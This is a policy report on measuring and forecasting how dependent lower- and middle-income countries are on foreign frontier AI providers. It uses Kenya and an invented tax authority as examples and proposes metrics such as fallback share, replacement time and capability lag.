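# Forecasting how far middle and lower income states can stay independent of frontier model providers

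## The ways countries without frontier labs get AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model whose capabilities are at or near the best available. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are American examples. The companies that train such models and sell access to them, called frontier model providers, are almost all in the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that these two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of AI computing power at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Other countries either use AI trained abroad or make do with something weaker.

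How a country gets its AI affects whether a foreign company or government could switch off the systems its ministries and hospitals use, and what would keep running if that happened. It also affects how much it would cost a country with a small budget to own more of the infrastructure.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes weights as the learned parameters that determine a model's behaviour. During training, computers work through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predict each next token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough adjustments, the model can give usable answers about tax law or maize disease.

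Training a large model is an industrial-scale job. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 15.6 trillion tokens to train the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights. Its engineers dealt with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments choosing a large language model (LLM).

Inference means running a trained model. A server loads the model's fixed weights and computes an answer to each request. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but the work recurs for as long as people use the system. Many countries have hardware fit only for inference. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of public clouds that sorts countries into a "Compute North", with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute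 South", which can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert", with no meaningful capacity.

A country can run models that it could never have trained. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can use them on machines with no connection to the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski report a common view among analysts that most of the economic value and nearly all the legal exposure lie in inference, although most of the money that governments announce goes to training.

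### One request, from the ministry to the power station

Suppose an official in Kenya's agriculture ministry asks a chatbot, in Swahili, what to tell farmers about a new maize pest. Kenya is a lower-middle-income country without a frontier lab. The answer depends on five layers: application, model, cloud, chips and power.

The official sees only the application, which a Nairobi software firm might have written for the ministry. Kenyans decide nearly everything about it, including which records it keeps and which ministry documents it looks up and sends to the model with the question. They also choose the model, and can switch to another later if the firm designed the software to allow it.

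The application then forwards the text to the model. If this is an American frontier model, the provider holds the weights and decides which version to serve, what to charge, what the model will refuse to do and who may have an account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 88% of the enterprise market for this kind of access, according to a 2025 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Lu and colleagues. The provider must also follow its own government's orders. In June 2026, a US export directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and customers around the world were affected.

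The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, which may well be outside Kenya. Chatham House finds that most countries depend almost entirely on American providers for cloud computing. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. A data centre in Kenya would change less than one might expect, because an American operator is subject to American law wherever its data centres are. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) read such promises as an admission that customers are still exposed to such orders.

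The servers contain AI chips, most of them designed by Nvidia and made in Taiwan. The US government controls their export. Meinhardt and colleagues note that these controls considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

Power is the bottom layer. Kenya needs electricity only for its own networks and devices if the servers are abroad, but the national grid limits how much computing it can host at home. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that regions short of grid capacity, water or connectivity face barriers to running AI, whatever software they have. Kenya's geothermal energy gives it an advantage, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe a geothermal data-centre campus as the centrepiece of its approach. The platforms and hardware on that campus would still be foreign.

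Kenya's control is therefore firm at the top of the chain, possible at the bottom and weak in between. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the American AI export programme, where partner countries decide how to configure a system and what rules govern its use, while the chips, frontier models and cloud underneath stay under American control. A country that buys from China instead mostly replaces one foreign supplier with another. The Chinese company Zhipu markets its models with on-site hardware to foreign governments, and CSET cites Kenya as an example of a country that could host AI locally this way and still depend on Chinese technology.

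### Four routes to a model

Lu and colleagues set out a longer menu of ways to buy or build, with several hybrids. For judging dependence, it reduces to four.

*Hosted access* means using a model on the provider's or a cloud company's machines, through an app or a programming interface (API). It is the quickest route and needs almost no local hardware. The customer usually pays by the token, and the data leave the government's own network. A government can instead pay for a dedicated copy, sometimes in a cloud it has approved. This keeps the version stable and can cost less than paying by the token if use is heavy and steady, but more if use is light. Providers commonly replace or retire versions within months to about a year, so customers have to keep switching to newer ones even if nothing else disrupts their service. The provider can also raise the price, alter the model or end the service,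 and the customer keeps only its own data and software.

A country can also run a *foreign open-weight model* without modifying it. The developer publishes the weights under a licence, and the country downloads them and runs the model on hardware that it owns or rents. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama are examples. People often call these models open-source, but Lu and colleagues point out that most developers release the weights without full details of the training data or process. The hardware can be a serious obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips, and answering users would take more. Chatham House judges reliance on foreign open models significantly better than reliance on closed ones, but still counts it as a dependence. The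 developer cannot take back a copy that the country has downloaded, but it can withhold the next version, and a chip or cloud company can refuse to supply the hardware.

*Adaptation* means training the same downloaded model further on local languages, data or tasks. SEA-LION, a government-funded project in high-income Singapore, has adapted Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma for Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese, Lao and Khmer, which many global models cover poorly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such a model costs single-digit millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for a frontier training programme in 2026. The country keeps its adapted weights, but the foreign developer decides whether to release a better base model for future adaptation.

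A *domestic model* is one that a country trains from scratch under its own control. Malaysia presents its ILMU model as fully homegrown, and Lu and colleagues report that it beats global models on tests in Malay. This route gives a government a say over every stage, including the choice of training data and the values the model reflects. But a country with its own models can still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. India has several language models of its own, yet it relies on Nvidia and AMD for chips and on American companies for much of its cloud, according to CSET. Foreign suppliers can refuse the chips and cloud capacity needed to train the next model, though they cannot take away the finished one.

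Most countries mix these routes. Vietnam, for instance, combines domestic platforms and a national cloud with partners as different as Nvidia and Huawei. The label "sovereign" is a poor guide to which route a product follows, since Meinhardt and colleagues found that most of the smaller companies selling "sovereign" AI build on foreign technology.

### Which countries count as middle or lower income

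The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per person, measured in US dollars and adjusted to smooth out exchange rate swings. It revises the list every 1 July. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds in force until mid-2027.

| Group | GNI per person in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Ethiopia |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria |
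| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, Indonesia, China |
| High | More than $14,375 | South Korea, Switzerland, Singapore |

The country examples in the table come from professional bodies' reprints of the World Bank's list. The low and lower-middle rows follow the American College of Gastroenterology's *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026). The upper-middle row follows *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026) from ACPE, an American accreditor of pharmacy education.

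Income groups help determine which countries can get cheap loans and development aid. Fortune (2026) reports that promotion to upper-middle income cuts off development funding, although China has been in that group for years and still borrows from the World Bank. The groups are a poor guide to AI capacity. China is an upper-middle-income country but trains frontier models, so this report counts it as a supplier. A country can also change group without changing much else. Togo rose to lower-middle income mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). A better guide to capacity is the list in the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025): connectivity (including energy), compute, local data and skills.

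"Middle power" and "Global South" are separate categories from "middle income" and "lower income". A middle power is a state with some international influence that is not a superpower. Chatham House applies the term to France, Japan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Indonesia and India. "Global South" is a loose political label for most of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. It has no income threshold, and many people include China and the rich Gulf states. Advice for either category may therefore not apply to a poor country. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024. Ethiopia can't use that experience to judge what it can afford.

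### Why governments want independence, and why some advisers object

CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aimed at greater self-reliance in AI by August 2026. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces such policies to four motives: security and continuity of critical systems, economic value, local language and law, and influence over international rules.

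Security covers spying, sabotage and loss of service. Few governments want to run a power grid or an emergency service on technology an adversary could interfere with. Loss of service has become the greater worry since June 2026. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on an expert workshop held that month, reports that the main foreign reaction to the withdrawal was alarm at an American "kill switch", rather than at the dangerous capabilities the episode had highlighted.

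Language is a more everyday concern. Lu and colleagues recall that when the SEA-LION team wanted to serve Lao and Khmer speakers, it found no good test sets in those languages and had to create its own. Without such tests, a provider cannot tell how badly its model serves those users.

A workable alternative also lets a country hold out for better terms, even if the country never uses it. The Stanford memo lists other sources of leverage, such as critical minerals, cheap energy and a large market, but warns that a country may be able to use them only once before suppliers diversify away from it. Cost is another reason to seek independence, because hosted access means recurring payments abroad at a price the vendor sets. Governments also fear remaining consumers of foreign AI while the skilled jobs go elsewhere. Some motives are less admirable, and Tanner and colleagues warn that governments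 can also use the language of sovereignty to justify censorship, surveillance and the protection of favoured companies.

Wayan Vota, a specialist in technology for development, argues in *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (2025) that poor countries building their own models would waste scarce money on inferior copies of what they can already rent. India's whole national AI programme has $1.25 billion, while four American companies spent more than $100 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the first half of 2024. Vota estimates that perhaps 10% of uses, such as military work, need local control, and recommends that governments concentrate on applications for the rest. He cites Intelehealth, a telemedicine platform that halved the time to diagnosis in low- and middle-income countries using global models tuned to local conditions.

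The case against training frontier models domestically is very strong, and supporters of sovereignty mostly concede it. Tanner and colleagues call independence across all layers of the AI stack structurally infeasible for almost any country. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, takes donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which gain from continued dependence, but Woodward and Rogoyski reach the same conclusion based on the costs. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argues that full autonomy conflicts with how the AI supply chain works. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, also published by Carnegie, calls complete sovereignty unrealistic for most nations but denies that they must therefore depend on the United States or China.

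The objection is weaker against the cheaper routes. Vota recommends adapting open models to local languages, which already gives a country weights that nobody can take back. He also compares foreign and local systems on quality and price while both are running, which leaves out what a country would lose if the foreign one stopped. How much that omission matters depends on how many uses could run on a weaker model. Vota gives no method for his 10%, and according to the Stanford memo, governments have often not worked out which of their uses need a frontier model.

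## Stating independence as a question that can be forecast

Nobody could settle the question "Will Kenya be AI-independent by 2030?" even once 2030 came. A minister could answer yes because the country had a new national data centre, and a critic could disagree because the chips inside it were American. There would then be no way to score a forecaster who had put the chance at 70%.

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) defines twelve key terms but not sovereignty, even though one of its indicators is the percentage of locally produced data "meeting the standards of sovereignty". Its other indicators include the number of AI-capable data centres (the target is three within five years), the number of locally developed foundation models, and the share of people using local rather than external AI. In *AI sovereignty in Kenya*, Ndemo and Ragnet (2025)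 use sovereignty to mean a mixture of infrastructure, governance, data ownership and human capital. A country could do well on most of these measures and still lose access to its chatbots if an American company closed its accounts.

The strictest reading of independence, control over every layer, is no more useful. Tanner and colleagues have already answered "no" for almost every country, and that answer doesn't help a government decide what to buy.

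### Rebuilding the question

A better version starts by naming a layer, such as models and the cloud services that run them, rather than chips or electricity. It also names one user within the country, such as Kenya's tax authority, because nobody can list everything a country does with AI. The tax authority's requests are in its server logs, so a forecaster can ask whether its AI tools will keep working without foreign model and cloud companies.

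The question also needs to specify which foreign providers it covers. Losing one provider is much less serious than losing every American company at once, and a Chinese supplier might keep serving Kenya in either case. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a commercial reason not to cut customers off, but that the June 2026 directive showed regulators can override this incentive. Someone worried about government orders should therefore ask about all American model and cloud companies together.

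The question should name a particular day. "By 2030" could mean the start or the end of the year, and a backup system that worked in 2028 may have lapsed by 2029.

The last thing the question must specify is the evidence that would settle it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* separates legal sovereignty, or formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, or the practical ability to monitor and run the infrastructure. A contract can prove legal sovereignty, but proving operational sovereignty requires switching the foreign services off and seeing what still works. With a threshold added, the question becomes: if every American model and cloud company stopped serving the Kenyan tax authority on 29 June 2029, would at least half of the authority's AI requests still get acceptable answers, as measured in a drill with published results?

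### Three quantities, worked for a tax authority

Forecasters can use three numbers to describe most of what a government would want to know about a cut-off. The *fallback share* is the share of the AI workload that would keep running at acceptable quality if access to foreign-hosted models stopped. *Replacement time* is how long it would take to restore the rest. *Capability lag* is the time between the frontier reaching some level of ability and a given alternative reaching it.

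Take an invented tax authority that handles a million AI requests a month with three tools.

| Tool | Route | Requests a month | Still served if the frontier provider withdraws | Still served if all American model and cloud companies withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer chatbot | Hosted access to an American frontier model | 600,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Translation | Adapted open-weight model on the authority's own servers | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
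| Coding assistant | Open-weight model on a rented American cloud | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 520,000 | 420,000 |

The chatbot does not fail completely, because the authority can redirect its questions to the model on its own servers. In a trial, that smaller model gives acceptable answers to half of them, mostly about deadlines and forms. The servers have room for only 120,000 extra requests, however, which is a fifth of the chatbot's traffic, so capacity sets the limit. If only the frontier provider withdraws, the fallback share is

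(0.6 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.52, or 52%.

If the American cloud goes too, the last term drops to zero and the share is 42%.

These figures count every request equally. Suppose the chatbot saves 2,000 staff hours a month, translation 1,000 and the coding assistant 3,000. The fallback share measured in hours is then 73% in the milder case and 23% in the harsher one. A forecaster can reasonably use either requests or hours, but has to choose one before the event.

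To measure capability lag, the authority needs a test, a pass mark and a named alternative. It writes 500 taxpayer questions and sets the pass mark at 90%. A frontier model first passes in February 2025 and a large open-weight model in December 2025, so the large model's lag is ten months. The smaller model on the authority's servers is still failing in December 2026. The forecaster should record its lag as at least 22 months, because leaving out unfinished cases would make lags look shorter than they are. Lags can also be negative. The adapted translation model might pass its own test four months before any frontier model does, if the large companies neglect that language.

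Replacement time depends on who has withdrawn. If only the frontier provider has withdrawn, the authority can rent more American cloud machines, install the large open-weight model and restore the whole chatbot in two weeks. If the American clouds have withdrawn too, it moves the coding assistant to a domestic data centre in three weeks, which raises the running share from 42% to 52%. The chatbot needs new servers, which take nine months. Reporting only the nine-month figure would leave out the early recovery, so it is better to report the share restored at several dates. The nine-month estimate also depends on someone still being willing to sell the authority chips.

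Other writers have argued for the ideas behind these numbers without quantifying them. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends that a country control a deliberately small amount of hardware, above all pooled compute, so that its dependence stays reversible. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, argues that what matters is whether a state can switch providers and impose conditions on them, not whether it controls every layer. Replacement time measures, in weeks, how quickly a state can switch.

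### How existing definitions fare

The most concrete existing definition concerns compute. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu split the idea into three levels: how much AI compute is in a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips they use. A researcher can check each level against public records, and the answers differ sharply between levels. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, their census of nine large cloud providers found AI chips in 33 countries, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also had domestic owners.

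Location is a poor guide to what would survive a withdrawal, and ownership is a better one. An American-run data centre in Nairobi would count as Kenyan compute at the territorial level, but its owner could close it. The nationality of the chips matters over a longer period, because a seller who refuses the next order does not switch off the servers already installed. The census covers only public clouds, with about 70% of the global market, so the invented authority's own servers, which provide its entire fallback in the harsher case, would not appear in it. Hawkins and colleagues say that the most relevant level depends on what a government is trying to achieve.

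CSET's framework separates a state's motives for wanting sovereign AI from the technical layers it builds or buys. It lists three motives: national interest (security and prosperity), technological sovereignty (control over sensitive data and critical infrastructure, and less reliance on foreign technology) and soft power. CSET attributes all three to India and mainly soft power to Singapore.

Separating motives from layers prevents the common mistake of scoring a programme on a goal it never had. Fallback share is a sensible test for a government that fears a cut-off, but a language test would be fairer for one that wants models to work better in Khmer. CSET calls the usual outcome "partial sovereignty" but gives no scale for measuring it. Its five country studies describe which layers are foreign, but they don't show whether a country has become more independent from one year to the next.

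Product labels are less reliable still. Meinhardt and colleagues, in their July 2026 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found that the smaller companies' claims to sovereignty rest mostly on where a system runs and under whose law, and much less on where its components come from. Their survey of "sovereign" clouds shows why a buyer should ask about continuity separately:

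- Some clouds remain under the American company's operation, with extra technical controls. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys elsewhere, so that it cannot read their data. The keys are no help if Microsoft stops the service.
- In others, a local company operates the American technology. S3NS, built on Google Cloud, and Bleu, built on Microsoft Azure, do this in France. The arrangement can block foreign demands for data, but the underlying technology is still American.
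- Disconnected clouds run on the customer's own site or in another secure facility, cut off from the American company's global network. Meinhardt and colleagues credit this design with keeping services going through a "kill switch", though they report doubts about how complete the separation is.

Only the disconnected cloud could safely count towards a fallback share without more evidence about what happens when the vendor leaves, and even that should be tested. Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the brief's authors consults for Google, but the finding does not make those companies look good.

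### A formal index, and what a weighted sum hides

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a mathematical definition. The two authors, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, give a country a score between 0 and 1 on each of four pillars: data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning how well AI reflects local languages and values. The sovereignty index S is a weighted sum:

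S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the weights add up to 1.

Spending raises each score with diminishing returns. For data, D = 1 − e^(−a·x), where x is spending and a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. If a is 1, the first unit of spending lifts D from 0 to 0.63 and the second only to 0.86. Models have an extra term, because a country needs both data and compute to build them:

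M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, with a ceiling of 1.

The larger θ is, the more data and compute reinforce each other.

Openness to foreign technology, O, runs from 0 (complete self-reliance) to 1 (highly networked). It does not enter S at all. Singh and Sengupta put it in a separate formula for national welfare:

W = α·S + (1 − α)·g·ln(1 + k·O) − λ·p·O.

Here α is the importance of sovereignty relative to openness, g and k set the benefits of openness, p is the exposure per unit of openness, and λ is the government's sensitivity to that risk. The best level of openness is (1 − α)·g/(λ·p) − 1/k, kept between 0 and 1. With α at 0.7, the paper's trial value for India, and invented values of g = 1, k = 4 and λ·p = 0.5, the best level is 0.35. If λ·p doubles, it falls to 0.05.

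The model is a reasonable aid to budgeting. It implies that a government should fund each pillar until the next rupee buys the same gain in every pillar, and that it should buy data and compute together. But the model has a serious flaw as a measure of independence, which can be illustrated with two invented countries.

| | Data | Compute | Models | Norms | Equal weights | Compute weighted 0.1, the rest 0.3 | Lowest score |
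|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Country B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Country A has excellent data and its own models but no computers to run them on. If foreign clouds closed, all its AI would stop, yet it scores higher than Country B under both sets of weights. The θ term does not prevent this, because a country without compute only misses a bonus. Singh and Sengupta give no values for the weights and suggest that ministries, states, academics and civil society groups score them, so two forecasters could get different results from the same facts.

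Taking the lowest score instead puts the countries in the right order, and the European Commission already uses this method when buying cloud services for EU institutions. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) gives each bidder a level from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, and a score that weights the objectives from 5% for the environment to 20% for the supply chain. According to the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a bidder's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, and the weighted score only ranks bidders who have met the minimum level. A company with full marks on everything except operations, which carry 15% of the weight, could score 85% with a zero on operations and still be excluded.

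A minimum rule can be too harsh. The Commission concluded that its top level was not realistic at present because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. If whole countries were rated by a minimum rule that included chips, nearly all would be at the bottom, and the ratings would show little about how they differ.

The remedy is to take the lowest layer score for each tool, counting only layers whose loss would stop that tool within the forecast period, and then add up the tools. The fallback share is calculated this way. The invented chatbot scored 0.5 for model quality and 0.2 for server capacity, so the lower figure went into the sum. Chip supply affects how quickly the authority can expand, so it belongs in replacement time.

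### Three questions with rules for settling them

*On 31 December 2029, will Kenya have a government-backed AI computing facility in operation?* The answer is yes if CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which CNAS plans to update every quarter, lists an infrastructure project in Kenya as "operational" in its first update after that date. CNAS defines "operational" as offering at least part of the project's services. It requires a national programme's computers to be in the country but allows a regional programme's to be anywhere in the region, so the question should specify that the computers are in Kenya. The government must have contributed at least $2 million, though CNAS researchers judge the scale themselves when the budget is not public. If CNAS has stopped publishing, a panel named in advance applies the same criteria. The question is relevant to replacement time because the invented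 authority needed three weeks to move a tool to an existing domestic site and nine months to equip a new one. Forecasters have little history to use because CNAS recorded Sub-Saharan Africa's first compute-focused projects, in Ghana and South Africa, only in the first half of 2026. A yes would not show independence from American hardware, as Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

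*On 29 June 2029, would at least half of the Kenyan tax authority's AI requests get acceptable answers without any American model or cloud company?* To settle this, the authority holds a drill in which it blocks those companies' services for three working days, from Wednesday 27 to Friday 29 June. Tax officers then mark a random sample of 500 requests without knowing which system answered, and count unanswered requests as failures. The answer is yes if at least 250 pass. The sample has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the rules should state that its result is final. The data source is the drill report, and the national audit office checks the logs. If the authority holds no drill, the question is void. Forecasters should account for the authority being more likely to hold one if it is confident of passing.

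*Will an open-weight model that fits on one eight-chip server match, within twelve months, the best score that a hosted frontier model sets during 2027 on a fixed test of Swahili tax questions?* A Kenyan university writes the test, keeps it secret so that developers cannot train on it, and publishes each new model's score. The gap is measured from the release of the frontier model that set the record to the day a matching model's weights appear on Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open-weight models. The question will be settled by 31 December 2028 at the latest. The university should make the test hard enough that the best model available at the start of 2027 gets only about half the questions right. On an easier test, both kinds of model could soon score close to 100%, and the gap would be a poor measure of the lag on harder work.

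## Measuring how dependent a country is today

Forecasting a fallback share for 2029 requires a rough estimate of the current one. Governments do not publish fallback shares, so forecasters have to estimate them from figures others collected for other purposes: estimates of how many people use AI, traffic to particular chatbots, lists of national projects, and counts of model downloads. It makes sense to start with how much a country uses AI and work down to what a single ministry runs on, because there is less public data at each step.

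### How many people use AI

Microsoft's estimates have the widest coverage, at 147 economies. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 15.4% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global South used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, against 27.5% in the Global North. Microsoft updated the figures in September. *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the second-quarter shares as 16.2% in the Global South and 28.8% in the Global North.

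| Period | Global South | Global North | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 13.1% | 22.9% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 14.1% | 24.7% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 15.4% | 27.5% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 16.2% | 28.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. The gap in percentage points has grown, but the ratio has hardly changed, so both groups are growing at about the same proportional rate. The South's level matters more than the gap for forecasting dependence. That level has risen by about three percentage points in a year and would reach roughly 25% by mid-2029 at that pace.

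The estimates start from telemetry, the anonymised activity records that Microsoft's software sends back to the company. These records cover only people who use Microsoft products, mostly on computers. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the estimates, therefore adjusts for access to devices and for use on phones. Microsoft also corrects for population, internet access and the market shares of different operating systems.

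The phone adjustment matters most in poorer countries. In a hypothetical country, 10% of adults use a PC, 40% have only a phone and 50% are offline. Telemetry shows that 40% of the PC users use AI, which is 4% of all adults. If phone-only users are a quarter as likely to use it, they add 4 percentage points and the national figure is 8%. If they are half as likely, they add 8 points and the figure is 12%. We cannot tell from PC records which assumption is right. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Microsoft's telemetry alone may introduce bias.

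Microsoft almost certainly estimated some of its national figures for regional groups, because 36 of the 147 economies in its table have the same shares as their neighbours in all three periods. Nigeria, Ghana, Niger, Togo and eight other West African countries have identical shares, which are 10.1% in the last period. Eight countries from Sudan to Tanzania share another set of figures. These figures can't show how countries in the same group differ, so they are unsuitable for comparing Nigeria with Niger. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

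Kenya's own figure was 8.7% in early 2026, but surveys give much higher ones. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* reports that 97.5% of surveyed Kenyan internet users had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate among 54 countries. Those data came from DataReportal, which had earlier published a figure for ChatGPT alone. Switch TV's *Kenya Tops Global ChatGPT Usage, Beating UAE and Israel* reports that earlier figure as 42.1% of internet users aged 16 and above.

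The figures differ partly because they use different denominators. The World Bank estimates that 54% of people in lower-middle-income countries use the internet. If Kenya matched that average, 42.1% of internet users would be about 23% of the population, still well over twice Microsoft's figure. The remaining difference probably comes from errors in both figures. People who answer surveys about their internet habits tend to be keener users than average, while Microsoft has little data on phone use in Kenya. A forecaster could reasonably use a range of 9% to 23% and treat the 97.5% as describing only the survey panel.

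The denominator also changes the comparison between North and South. About 66% of people in the Global South use the internet, against 90% in the North. Dividing the first-quarter AI shares by these figures shows that roughly 23% of internet users in the South and 31% in the North use AI, so most of the North's lead comes from connectivity. Misra and colleagues read the pattern as latent demand. The pattern also means that a country can become more exposed to foreign providers simply because more people get online, without its government deciding anything about AI.

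User shares measure exposure only loosely, because they count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a quarter the same as a tax officer who relies on one all day. They also don't show which company provided the chatbot.

### Whose models they use

In mid-2025, more than 40% of ChatGPT's global traffic came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank. This is good evidence that people there use an American provider on a large scale. They still use it less per person than people in high-income countries, which have only 17% of the world's population.

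This statistic is middle-income countries' share of ChatGPT's traffic, but a forecaster needs ChatGPT's share of each country's AI use. Brazil could account for 5% of ChatGPT's visits whether Brazilians sent ChatGPT half of their AI requests or nearly all of them. Chatbot traffic is also weak evidence of how much governments depend on these models, because government software usually calls a model through an API.

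Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives a more useful measure, a provider's share of each country's market. It puts the share of the Chinese company DeepSeek at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa is two to four times that in other regions. If DeepSeek's share were 5% elsewhere, its share in Africa would be 10% to 20%, and other companies would hold most of the African market.

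Microsoft does not explain whether these shares count users, visits or requests. If they come from the same telemetry as the user estimates, the Russian figure is among the least reliable. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and presents DeepSeek's growth as a channel for Chinese influence. But its explanation of the pattern is plausible. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, Huawei and other Chinese firms promote it in Africa, and its strongest markets are places where American services are restricted or access to foreign technology is limited.

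Belarus and Cuba would therefore lose less than most countries if every American company withdrew. But Microsoft estimates that only 9.6% and 6.7% of their working-age people use AI, so DeepSeek's half of the market is a limited fallback. A high DeepSeek share also doesn't make a country independent. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but people who use its chatbot rely on the company's own hosted service, which it could close. Only organisations that have downloaded the weights and run them locally are safe from that, and market-share figures don't distinguish them from chatbot users.

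Usage figures are also harder to interpret as dependence when people have accounts with several providers. The 42.1% of Kenyan internet users who used ChatGPT may also use Gemini or DeepSeek, and those who do could switch within minutes. A ministry's dependence is better measured from its invoices, which show whom it pays, and its server logs, which show where each request went.

### What governments have built

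The CNAS Sovereign AI Index is the best public list of attempts to reduce dependence. To get in, a project has to meet three conditions:

- A government must support it through both a document, such as a contract or an official strategy that names the project, and a real contribution, such as money, land or computing time.
- It must have the explicit aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, for security, economic or cultural reasons.
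- It must involve substantial work on infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government's share has to be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data.

The CNAS index excludes China, the United States, anything announced or activated before December 2022, and contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf access to commercial AI. It therefore records efforts to become independent but not dependence itself. For example, a government's entry would not change if it moved every ministry onto an American chatbot.

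The index's 184 projects are spread over 67 countries, up from 16 governments with projects in 2023. Ten countries appeared for the first time in the first half of 2026. Two are in Africa (Ghana and Egypt), five in Asia and the Pacific (Pakistan, Nepal, Cambodia, the Philippines and Papua New Guinea) and three in Latin America and the Caribbean (Uruguay, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic). CNAS describes all ten as lower- and middle-income economies, although the World Bank classifies Uruguay as high-income.

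The number of countries on the list can overstate how much each is doing, since 40% of them have only one project. About 70% of the projects added in the first half of 2026 came from countries already on the list. India is the main exception among poorer countries. It has 11 projects, more than any other country, and is one of the few places with working programmes in compute, models and data together.

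Investment is far more concentrated in a few countries than projects are. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of all disclosed investment, and two high-income countries, the UAE and Japan, account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. The totals are a poor measure of what exists because they mix money spent with budgets, contracts and announced intentions.

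A count of infrastructure projects reveals little about their scale. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud and the University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative each count as one project, though the first has more than 800 times the budget of the second. The Abu Dhabi cloud is already running, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Cape Town project is still in development, with a grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million), and aims to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third.

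CNAS labels each project on its list as announced, in procurement, in development or operational, and warns that announced projects may be delayed or never happen. A forecaster estimating today's fallback share should count only the operational ones and check who can use them, because machines reserved for university researchers will not be available for public services such as answering taxpayers' questions.

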